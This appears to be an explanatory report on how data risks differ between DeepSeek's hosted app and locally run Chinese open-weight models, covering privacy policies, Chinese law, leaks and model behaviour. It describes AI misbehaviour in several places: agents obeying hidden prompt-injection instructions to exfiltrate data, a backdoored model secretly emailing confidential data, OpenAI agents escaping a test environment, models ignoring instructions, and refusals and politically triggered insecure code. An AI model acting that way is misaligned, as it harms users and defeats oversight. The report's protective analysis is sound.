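# Running Chinese open-weight AI models locally or using hosted Chinese apps: how the risks differ

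## What happens to the data that people type into a hosted Chinese app?

Chinese companies publish some of the most capable AI models that anyone can download. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention to these models in January 2025 with R1. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models, and the Beijing company Moonshot AI makes Kimi. These companies offer their models both as downloadable files and through apps, websites or programming interfaces (APIs) that run on the companies' own servers.

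The files contain the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. A model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes these numbers, although the training data and training code usually stay private. The computer scientist Stoyanovich (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, told a US House subcommittee that a language model answers a prompt by predicting the most likely sequence of words from patterns in its training text. Inference software splits the prompt into short pieces called tokens, uses the weights to calculate which token should come next, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The computer running this software ordinarily holds the prompt in readable form, so whoever controls that computer can read, log or copy what the user typed.

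People can use the same Chinese model in three ways. A hosted app sends what they type to servers that the model's developer runs. A third-party host downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own machines. Microsoft, for instance, offers DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on its Azure cloud. Users or their employers can also run the weights locally, on hardware they control, with inference software such as Ollama or vLLM.

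Some Chinese open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary laptop, which has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter. DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs over 300 gigabytes in the same format. Both models need server hardware. People who run "DeepSeek" on a laptop usually have a smaller model, often a distilled one, meaning that a developer trained it on the large model's outputs.

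Most people use a hosted app rather than download a model. DeepSeek's app is the best documented, because regulators and security researchers in several countries examined it within weeks of its rise in popularity. Alibaba and Moonshot have their own policies for their services, so the details below apply only to DeepSeek.

### What DeepSeek collects and where it keeps it

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* described DeepSeek's privacy policy in late January 2025. DeepSeek reserved the right to collect dates of birth, email addresses, phone numbers and passwords, along with typed and spoken prompts, uploaded files, IP addresses, phone models and cookies. It also said that advertisers and other partners gave it information about users' activity elsewhere, including their purchases online and in shops.

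One item in DeepSeek's privacy policy, "keystroke patterns or rhythms", caused particular alarm. It refers to how a person types rather than the words themselves, which DeepSeek receives anyway when the user presses send. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged* explained that typing patterns can identify an individual and may help someone infer passwords. DeepSeek deleted the item when it revised the policy on 14 February 2025, but the deletion does not establish what the app's code measured before or after.

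Accounts conflict on whether DeepSeek told its first wave of users that their data would sit in China. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, maintains that the version of 5 December 2024, in force when the app took off, was silent about storage and that DeepSeek acknowledged the location only in February 2025. People who read the policy in January 2025 found otherwise:

- The Italian data protection authority, in Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), recorded that under the policy then on the website DeepSeek kept its data in the People's Republic of China. (The order dates that policy to 5 December 2025, evidently a slip for 2024.)
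- The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) made the same statement and cited the section it came from, "Where We Store Your Information".
- The consumer groups behind Euroconsumers' *Notification pursuant to Article 144 of the Code* (2025), a complaint of 28 January, objected to the storage in China.

Tom's Hardware also reported that the December 2024 policy named China. The policy almost certainly did, because four separate readings from the same few days are better evidence than a recollection a year later. In February, DeepSeek added a supplement for Europe that repeated the point, which may explain the confusion.

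DeepSeek's February 2025 privacy policy said data was stored on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China" (DeepSeek, 2025). The version of 22 December 2025 was more direct, and the revision of 10 February 2026 kept its wording: "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data in People's Republic of China" (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek has no European or American subsidiary that collects prompts first and forwards them, so they go straight from the user's phone to the Chinese company. Christakis adds that DeepSeek has not offered Europeans storage closer to home.

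Under the 2026 policy, DeepSeek may pass personal data to service providers, other companies in its corporate group and a buyer of the business. It may also give data to law enforcement agencies, public authorities and copyright holders when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. It keeps prompts as long as the user has an account, and longer if it believes it has a legal duty or a "legitimate business interest" in doing so. Users can delete their chat history in the settings.

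Between February 2025 and February 2026, DeepSeek changed its policies to allow itself broader use of user data in training. It added "foundation model training and optimization" to the list of tasks that its group companies perform. In the European supplement, it expanded the categories of data it may use to improve and train its technology from four (prompts, messages to the company, device and network data, and logs) to seven, adding account data, location and cookies. The February 2025 revision offered no way to opt out of training, but the December 2025 policy gives European users that right, and the terms of use mention a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". Christakis doubts that European regulators can verify whether DeepSeek honours opt-out requests.

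People who have never opened DeepSeek's app may still send text to its servers when they use a writing assistant or customer-service bot with an unfamiliar brand. Other developers can build such products on DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek excludes the users of those products from its policy and leaves the developer to inform them.

Tests of the software found problems that no policy mentions. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported that experts had warned that DeepSeek's mobile apps used encryption keys written into the code and sent some user and device data to Chinese companies unencrypted. Anyone who can intercept unencrypted data on the network can read it, wherever the server is.

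### What Chinese authorities can demand

Euroconsumers told the Italian regulator that Chinese law obliges companies to give the state unrestricted access to personal data, but it did not name a statute. Three are relevant. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Cybersecurity Law, also in force since 2017, requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crime. Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law fits a chatbot most closely, because it requires organisations that hold data to cooperate when police or state security agencies need it to protect national security or investigate crime.

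The text of these laws places some limits on the agencies, so "unrestricted" is an overstatement. Article 35 requires them to follow strict approval procedures, and the National Intelligence Law contains a general duty to respect individual rights. But the approval comes from within the state, no independent judge has to sign a warrant, and a company has little prospect of contesting a demand in public. DeepSeek is a Chinese company with its servers in China, so it falls under all three laws, and its privacy policy already allows it to comply.

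There is little evidence that any agency has used these powers on DeepSeek's chats. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a committee of the US House of Representatives, asserted that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data to the PRC" through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator on a US list of Chinese military firms. The link had surfaced two months earlier, when Tau (2025), in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*, reported for the Associated Press that researchers had found code in DeepSeek's web login that could send some login information to China Mobile. An outside expert who examined the code saw no such transfer in his tests. The code is evidence of a possible channel, but it does not show that China Mobile received chats, let alone that an intelligence agency read them.

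In June 2025 a senior US State Department official, speaking anonymously to Reuters, alleged that DeepSeek shares user information with Beijing's surveillance network, but offered no public evidence. China's Foreign Ministry has denied that the government asks companies to collect and store data, according to the news site Nukta. The denial does little to settle the matter, because the three laws concern access to data that companies already hold.

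The absence of a documented case is hard to interpret because intelligence demands rarely become public in any country, and Article 7 bars Chinese companies from disclosing them. A user who waits for proof would probably never get it. The legal power is certain even though its use on DeepSeek's data is unproven, so a person deciding what to type has to base that decision on the existence of the power.

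### The transfers that South Korea found

The best evidence of DeepSeek passing prompts to another company comes from South Korea. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission examined the period from 15 January to 15 February 2025, after which DeepSeek suspended the service there. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the commission found that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers in its policy. One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, also received the text of users' prompts. It is a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

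DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers and told the commission that it used Volcano Engine's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience. It said that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity from ByteDance's other operations and that nobody would use the data for marketing. The PIPC accepted that DeepSeek could use a cloud provider but judged the transfer of prompts unnecessary. DeepSeek blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April 2025, and the commission recommended that it delete those already sent.

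Many headlines repeated a figure of 1.5 million affected users, which may be too high. The PIPC put daily use at about 50,000 people, and multiplying that by thirty days gives 1.5 million. If the estimate was made that way, it counts a daily user thirty times, and the number of distinct people was probably much smaller.

Under this pressure, DeepSeek added an opt-out from training on 17 March, as Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* reported, and introduced age checks. On 28 April it published a Korean version of its policy and reopened downloads, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

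The finding includes no evidence that the Chinese state was involved. Software companies routinely send data to cloud contractors, and Nam Seok, who led the investigation, noted that ChatGPT also moves Korean users' data abroad. He objected that DeepSeek had sent the data without telling its users or asking their permission. The transfer gave a second Chinese company, subject to the same disclosure laws as DeepSeek, a copy of users' prompts, and users could not have learned this from the privacy policy.

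### The database that Wiz found open

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, checked how well DeepSeek protected the systems it exposed to the internet. They first listed DeepSeek's public web addresses and found about 30 subdomains. Most, including the chatbot, a status page and documentation for developers, looked harmless.

Websites normally use two numbered channels, ports 80 and 443. When the researchers tried others, two hosts responded on ports 8123 and 9000. These ports led to a ClickHouse database, an open-source system that companies often use to store and search large volumes of logs. It required no password or other credentials. ClickHouse's built-in web page for typing database commands was also open, and the researchers entered the command that lists all tables. They reported that the search had taken minutes.

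One table, log_stream, held more than a million entries dating from 6 January 2025. They contained chat history in plain text, API keys (secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service), the names of internal services and details of how DeepSeek's backend worked. The number of entries is not the number of leaked chats, and Wiz did not publish a count of the people affected. An outsider would have had full control over the database and, depending on its configuration, might have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server. Wiz did not test this because, for ethical reasons, its researchers stopped after looking at what the database contained.

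Wiz reported the problem to DeepSeek and says that DeepSeek "promptly" closed the access, but Wiz did not say how many hours this took. The length of the exposure is uncertain because the database may not have become reachable from outside on the date of the oldest log entry. It is also not publicly known whether anyone else got in before Wiz. Earlier access is quite possible, since Wiz got in quickly using standard methods that criminals and foreign intelligence services also use, but no one has shown that it happened.

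### Which part of the risk is Chinese

DeepSeek's engineers left the database without a password during a burst of growth, a mistake that had nothing to do with Chinese law or the Chinese government. Wiz concluded that the pressing dangers in AI services across the industry come from ordinary infrastructure mistakes. Any service that stores readable chats can expose them, including American ones. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. DeepSeek's mistake was more elementary and exposed more, which is a reason to doubt the company's security at that time.

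Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, said in the group's *China’s DeepSeek AI is watching what you type* (2025) that the privacy problems extend beyond Chinese platforms, since American AI companies use personal information too. AI companies commonly train on users' prompts and keep chats for long periods.

American courts can also force companies to disclose user data. In the copyright lawsuits that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. De-identification removes names and account details, but people often reveal who they are in what they write. The users were not parties to the case, and most had no reason to expect that a newspaper's lawyers might read their chats.

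The two legal systems handle such demands differently. OpenAI fought the order in open court, where a judge weighed the users' privacy against the publishers' need for evidence and issued a public ruling. American intelligence agencies have secret powers too, but a court of independent judges must approve many of their demands, and large American providers publish counts of the government requests they receive. Chinese agencies approve their own demands. Christakis notes that DeepSeek has disclosed nothing about possible access by Chinese authorities.

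The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in January 2025 that mainland Chinese law governed DeepSeek's terms of use and that lawsuits had to be filed in the court for the company's registered office. A foreign customer would have no pre-trial discovery, which American litigants use to obtain an opponent's documents, so they could hardly prove a breach. The firm concluded that this left DeepSeek practically "judgment proof". Regulators have had mixed results. South Korea obtained changes within weeks, but Italy's order to stop processing Italians' data has not ended its storage in China.

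How much this matters depends on the user. For someone who asks for recipes, the more likely harm is a leak or unwanted profiling, and the host's nationality makes little difference. Nationality matters much more for a Chinese dissident abroad, a government official, or an engineer at a company whose rivals have ties to the Chinese state, because the authorities interested in what these people type have legal power over the server.

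A company that uses DeepSeek's weights on Azure sends its prompts to Microsoft, under Microsoft's contract and security practices, and DeepSeek does not ordinarily receive them. Chinese agencies then have no Chinese operator from which to demand those prompts. But the text is still readable on Microsoft's servers, where an intruder might reach it or an American court might order Microsoft to release it.

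## Can a model running on the user's own machine send data out?

Open-source advocates say that a Chinese model sends nothing to China when people run it on their own hardware. In *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Ferrari (2026) says without qualification that such models "do not send anything anywhere". According to the news site Semafor, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, regardless of who made the model. This broader argument also covers Western cloud companies.

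Christakis accepts that running DeepSeek's weights on an organisation's own machines keeps prompts away from DeepSeek's servers and from Chinese disclosure laws, but says this does not fix weaknesses in the model's behaviour. Ferrari agrees that questions remain about where the weights came from and who has altered them since.

In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP warned that a company adopting a Chinese model also takes in the influence of its developers. But they accepted that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when the models run on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

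### Why the weights cannot send anything by themselves

A weights file is a long list of numbers and cannot open a network connection. The inference software does all its arithmetic with these numbers on the user's computer, so the model still works after the user unplugs the network cable and turns off the Wi-Fi.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made the same point in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, in a passage Willison quotes, writing that weights alone "cannot reveal anything to their creators". But he added that many companies avoid Qwen and DeepSeek even on their own premises because, without the training data, they cannot rule out that the model has learned hidden behaviour.

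In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used a locally run Chinese model to analyse data from an attack on its systems by OpenAI models that had escaped their isolated test environment. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported that leading American models had declined to analyse the data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. According to F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, Hugging Face kept the data in-house by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure.

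If a model works with the network cable unplugged, it does not need a connection, but the software that runs its weights can still send data out once the cable is back in. Some programs do so openly. vLLM sends its developers anonymous statistics about the hardware and type of model in use, though not the prompts, unless the operator turns this off. Since September 2025, Ollama has offered some large models that run on its own servers, with "cloud" in their names. Prompts to these models go to a third-party host, even though the user types them into the same program as before.

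### Code that runs when a model loads

Opening a malicious model file can run a program that reads documents on the computer and sends them away. Many older model files use Pickle, a storage format from the programming language Python. A Pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the stored data, and those instructions can include any command the file's author chooses. F5 Labs reports that attackers have hidden harmful programs in model files, and warns that a sharing site's scans do not guarantee safety. The newer Safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so an attacker has no place to put commands.

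DeepSeek released R1 in the Safetensors format. Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, checked the official files when they were released and found no backdoors, code-execution flaws or other vulnerabilities. This kind of scan checks the files for dangerous code but cannot establish how the trained model will behave.

Safe weights can still come with unsafe code, because inference software also needs the model's architecture (the calculations to perform and their order). Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library already contains the architectures of established models. For a new design, users may have to run Python code that the developer supplies with the weights. Transformers runs that code only if the user sets trust_remote_code=True.

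R1 required that setting when it came out, according to *DeepSh*t*, a 2025 report by Martin, Stangl and colleagues for the security company HiddenLayer. They found nothing overtly malicious in the code in DeepSeek's official repository, but warned that this could change at any moment. A repository's owner can replace the code after a reviewer has approved it. Users can protect themselves by keeping the exact version they checked and refusing automatic updates. People who run models through Ollama rarely have to decide whether to turn the setting on, since Ollama has its own code for the architectures it supports.

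Copies altered by strangers are a greater concern than DeepSeek's own files. Within days of R1's release, a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returned more than a thousand models. Many were legitimate, such as versions compressed or adapted for medicine. Protect AI flagged several as unsafe or suspicious because they could run arbitrary code when loaded or had suspicious architectures. It did not report that any of them had stolen data, and a file may be able to run code because its creator was careless rather than malicious. Protect AI and HiddenLayer both sell tools for checking models, so they have a commercial interest in people worrying about the danger, but the way Pickle works is not in dispute.

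Someone in any country could hide malicious code in a copy of a Chinese model, and could do the same with an American one. Users can avoid most of this risk by downloading Safetensors files from the developer's official page and not allowing extra code to run.

### Local servers that outsiders can reach

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An operator who wants to reach the model from a phone or another office can change one setting so that Ollama accepts requests over the network. If no firewall or password protects it, anyone on the internet may then be able to use the model.

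Over 293 days, researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. That is the total for the whole period, and fewer were open on any given day. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the activity.

The exposure had little to do with where the models came from. Meta's Llama family was the most common on these machines, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. China had more exposed hosts than any other country, a little over 30% of the total, according to The Hacker News (2026).

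An outsider who finds an open host can use its computing power at the owner's expense, but ordinarily cannot read the owner's earlier prompts just by querying the model. The danger to data is greater if the owner has set up retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. The outsider could then ask for a summary of a project roadmap or for any passwords in the files. SentinelLABS saw set-ups consistent with this arrangement but did not report any thefts.

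SentinelLABS also found that more than 48% of the hosts advertised "tool calling", the ability to request actions from other software, and took this as a sign that operators had connected them to external systems. The figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama lists the capability for any model that supports it, whether or not the operator has connected a tool.

Leaving a host exposed is the same kind of mistake as leaving a database open, as Wiz found DeepSeek had done, except that the user's own organisation makes it. A hospital that moves from a hosted app to a local server must secure that server itself, and a small hospital may do this worse than a large cloud company.

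### Agents that can be turned against their users

A model by itself only produces text, but a local model can send data out once its user gives it a tool that reaches the network, such as email or a web browser. An agent program gives the model a list of tools and checks its output for requests in a set format. If the model outputs a request to email some text to an address, the program sends the message.

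In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will later read. The model receives this material in the same stream of text as the user's request and cannot reliably tell the two apart. If the model follows the hidden instructions, the agent may send the user's files or passwords to the attacker.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, measured this weakness in an evaluation released on 30 September 2025 that compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore describe the models that people can download, with no influence from DeepSeek's servers.

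In a hijacking test, evaluators give an agent an ordinary task, such as handling correspondence, and the agent comes across an attacker's instructions while doing it. The evaluators then check whether the agent carried out those instructions. CAISI had earlier run such tests in AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments for office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack.

Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow the malicious instructions. Christakis reports that R1-0528 tried to send out users' login details, one of the most damaging tasks, in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of tests, while GPT-5 sent none. The agents worked in a simulation, so no real passwords left any machine, but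 the tests show that running these models locally did not protect them from hijacking.

The stolen data in such an attack goes to whoever wrote the hidden instructions. That could be a criminal with no connection to China, in which case DeepSeek would receive nothing. American models are vulnerable too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, though some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

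At least one newer Chinese model resists hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models did in 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) used a simulated workspace with emails, calendar entries and documents. From 31 publicly available attacks, CAISI selected the one that worked best in trial runs for each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in the final test.

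CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. This adaptive test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, although it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. CAISI also tested the American models with their developers' additional safeguards and the open-weight models without any, because a person who downloads the weights gets none. Some of the gap may therefore come from the safeguards rather than the models.

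CAISI again ran the Chinese weights on its own cloud servers, and it cautioned that hosted versions might score differently, especially on security. A host can add filters or change settings that affect how often an attack succeeds. Many local users may also see different results, because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit format, while people whose computers have less memory often run 4-bit copies or small distilled models.

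Other tests also suggest that models from the same country differ widely. In July 2026, three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models ranked in the top ten on F5 Labs' index of resistance to attacks on agents. One of them, with 4 billion parameters, scored 91.04 on that index but 58 on a separate F5 index covering common prompt injection (slipping instructions into a model's input) and jailbreaks. The three models also performed poorly on general tasks, so they may have resisted some attacks because they couldn't complete the attacker's task.

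A good result for one version may not carry over to the next. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, which repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security research firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This is a different fault from obeying an attacker's instructions, but it also matters for an agent that has permission to send email.

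An agent could in principle leak data without any outside attacker, because its training had taught it to. Kaplan (2026) demonstrated this in *The Mole in the Model* with a very small Qwen model he had retrained. The model acted as an assistant at a drug company and was meant to behave normally until it encountered confidential research data. In his published example, it tried to email the data to an outside address and gave the user a helpful answer that did not mention the email. The email tool was a dummy, so nothing was sent.

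Kaplan put the behaviour into the model himself, so the demonstration is not evidence that Alibaba or any other developer has done so. He looked for public evidence that a state supplies its AI companies with such backdoors and found none, and he says the same reasoning applies to Western developers. His employer, Origin, sells software that monitors what agents do. The experiment does show that running a model locally does not by itself prevent data from being sent out, since the retrained model would attempt the same email on a laptop or an American cloud. But the attack also needs a tool that can send data. If the agent program allows messages only to approved addresses, the model's request to write to a stranger fails, whether it came from training or from a hijacker.

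### One patient's letter in four set-ups

Suppose a hospital clerk wants to summarize a letter that includes a patient's name and diagnosis. The clerk could use DeepSeek in four ways.

| Where the clerk pastes the letter | Who can read it in normal use | Who else might obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) DeepSeek's hosted app | The clerk, DeepSeek and contractors that process its prompts | Chinese authorities, or an intruder at DeepSeek or a contractor |
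| (b) The same weights on a Western cloud | The clerk, authorised hospital staff and, technically, the cloud company | Courts and authorities with power over the cloud company, or an intruder |
| (c) An offline workstation | People with access to the workstation | Someone who steals or copies its disk or backups |
| (d) A local agent with email access | People with access to the machine and anyone the agent emails | An attacker whose hidden instructions the agent follows |

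In (a), the letter leaves the hospital as soon as the clerk presses send. Deleting the chat afterwards does not undo the disclosure, and what happens to the letter then depends on DeepSeek's policy and security.

In (b), the letter goes to the cloud company instead of DeepSeek. The hospital still has to trust the cloud company, whose contract determines how long it keeps the letter and which staff may look at it. Airbnb uses Chinese models in a similar way. According to IANS, it told congressional investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts.

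In (c), the model can't send the letter out, even if it has a hidden flaw, because the workstation has no connection to send it over. The remaining risks are the same as for any computer that holds medical records, such as the next user opening a saved chat. The summary may also be weaker, because DeepSeek's full-size models need server hardware and an ordinary workstation can run only a smaller one.

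The workstation in (d) may run the same model as in (c), but the clerk has connected it to the hospital's email and asked it to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward recent patient letters to an outside address. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so the clerk cannot see it but the model can read it. If the model follows the instruction, the agent program sends the letters through the hospital's own mail account. A firewall that blocks every address in China would not stop this, because the email leaves through a mail server that the hospital trusts. If the hospital lets the agent write drafts but not send them, the letters stay inside the hospital until a person presses send, and that person may notice the strange address.

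## Which risks stay in the weights wherever they run?

Running a model locally keeps whatever the developer trained into the weights. It removes only what the hosted service adds around the model, including some censorship and some protection against misuse. For example, if a hospital takes its workstation offline, a patient's letter stays in the building, but the model still writes the same summary of it.

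### Censorship in the service and in the model

A company can censor a hosted chatbot by running a separate filter that blocks certain subjects in questions and answers, or by training the model itself to refuse or to repeat the official line. A person who downloads the weights avoids the filter but still gets the trained behaviour.

A technology writer's informal comparison in January 2025 found signs of both. The writer asked DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models whether anything politically significant happened in China in 1989, and whether Xi Jinping is a good president. On a laptop, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 2.5 answered both questions. DeepSeek's website refused both, while Alibaba's answered the first and returned an error message for the second. On Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Finland and France, Qwen answered both, but DeepSeek refused the question about 1989.

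DeepSeek's refusal on Nebius, a service the company did not run, doesn't fit the writer's conclusion that the censorship happens in the cloud. The laptop also ran an older DeepSeek model than the company's website, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves. The test used only two questions, which is very little evidence.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) provides clearer evidence of trained refusals. The cybersecurity company ran the full DeepSeek-R1 weights without DeepSeek's app or API, so no outside filter could interfere. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. When R1 refused, the reasoning it wrote before answering often contained a detailed plan for the code, but its answer was a one-line apology.

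CAISI, which also ran the weights itself, found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models. It later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but not much in English.

Other tests show a similar effect of language. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes a test by the research project SpeechMap, in which Qwen3's censorship was most thorough in Chinese, still present in English and patchy in Finnish. A study in *PNAS Nexus* put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models, and every model refused more often in Chinese. But the gap between Chinese and foreign models was wider than the gap between languages, so asking in English does not solve the problem. A company that tests a model only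 in English may miss what its Chinese-speaking customers will see.

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 bar generative AI services from producing certain content, such as incitement to subvert state power. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China, and the anoni.net community found no provision on publishing weights. But if a developer trains one model for both its app and its downloadable weights, foreign users who run the weights get the same refusals.

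Because the weights are public, other people can change them. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes how the company retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Nous wrote 803 prompts on subjects such as surveillance and democracy, and used another language model to identify answers in which the model being tested adopted the Chinese state's account as its own. Retraining reduced the share of such answers from 22% to 0.9%. The share was 16% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 15% for Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and below 1% for the American and European models in the test. The retrained model's score for stating the relevant facts rose only from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 5, so it still left out a good deal. Nous made both the model and the test, but it published the test so that others can repeat it.

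Another company, Interpretic AI, edited the weights of the same Qwen model and tested it in Chinese on 113 sensitive questions. According to the anoni.net community, censored answers fell from 98 to 4. Interpretic did not say which model graded the answers or whether a person checked the results, and it cautioned that a substantive answer may still be wrong.

Developers can also use a Chinese model to train a different one. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported for Semafor that the AI company CTGT had trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's answer to a question about detention camps for Uyghurs was that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model's answer was that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs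 of prompts and found that the censorship had not carried over. It tested only one pairing of models and could not explain the result.

Some Western products inherit restrictions. In *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, Leybovich (2026) examined decision models, small models that control what an AI system may answer or search for. On a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted, the model Perplexity built on Qwen rated requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests about other places. Google's own decision model also showed a gap of about 5 points. Leybovich works for Hirundo, which modifies models to remove such behaviour.

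Running a model locally therefore removes the host's filter, but the censorship trained into the weights remains until someone retrains the model. This may hardly matter to a firm that uses the model to sort invoices. It matters more to a newsroom or a school, where missing facts in a confident answer are harder to notice than a refusal.

### Weaker code for some customers

CrowdStrike's main experiment tested whether political words affect a model's work on tasks unrelated to politics. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. They kept each task the same and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. One version told R1 that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Pairing each task with 121 versions of the system prompt made 6,050 prompts. The researchers sent each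 one five times to allow for random variation, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

A second language model scored the code for security. A CrowdStrike analyst graded 85 of the answers by hand to check its scores, and the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With nothing added to the instructions, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. This rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike rounded this to "almost 50%" and reported it as "up to 50%" in its headline finding. Each version of the instructions produced at most 250 answers, so the difference is at most about 20 answers. The wider pattern is more convincing than this one figure, since mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

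In one example, the researchers asked for PHP code to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure version when they named no customer. When they said the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, it put passwords or other secrets directly in the code, handled users' data unsafely and produced invalid PHP. It also wrote that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur group but left the administrators' page, which contained sensitive user data, open to anyone. The website it built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

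CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that political training may have led the model to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with bad things, and that this association affected its code. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

The effect also appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller distilled version of R1 that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. This matters to local users, who are more likely to run a distilled version than the full model. It also limits what can be concluded from CTGT's result, because distillation can evidently pass on some unwanted behaviour.

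Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports a similar test of newer models. In May 2026 the US defence contractor compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on eight tasks that involved writing, checking or changing code. It varied the customer in 27 ways and repeated key tests up to 15 times. The table shows how much each model's vulnerability score changed when the customer was a US federal agency, and the share of requests each model refused for US government work on subjects sensitive in China. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* matched the refusal figures to the models.

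| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Qwen3-Coder's result is striking, but the other three Chinese models changed little or moderately. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude. The figures do not support the claim that Chinese models in general write worse code for Americans.

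Booz Allen's study also has problems. Its technical appendix counts 3,389 runs but says only 1,016 were scored for vulnerabilities "due to refusals". Refusals can hardly explain so many unscored runs, since four of the five models refused at most 54% of even the tasks most likely to provoke refusals. The appendix also says the Chinese models refused the China-related tasks "in all cases", but its chart contradicts this.

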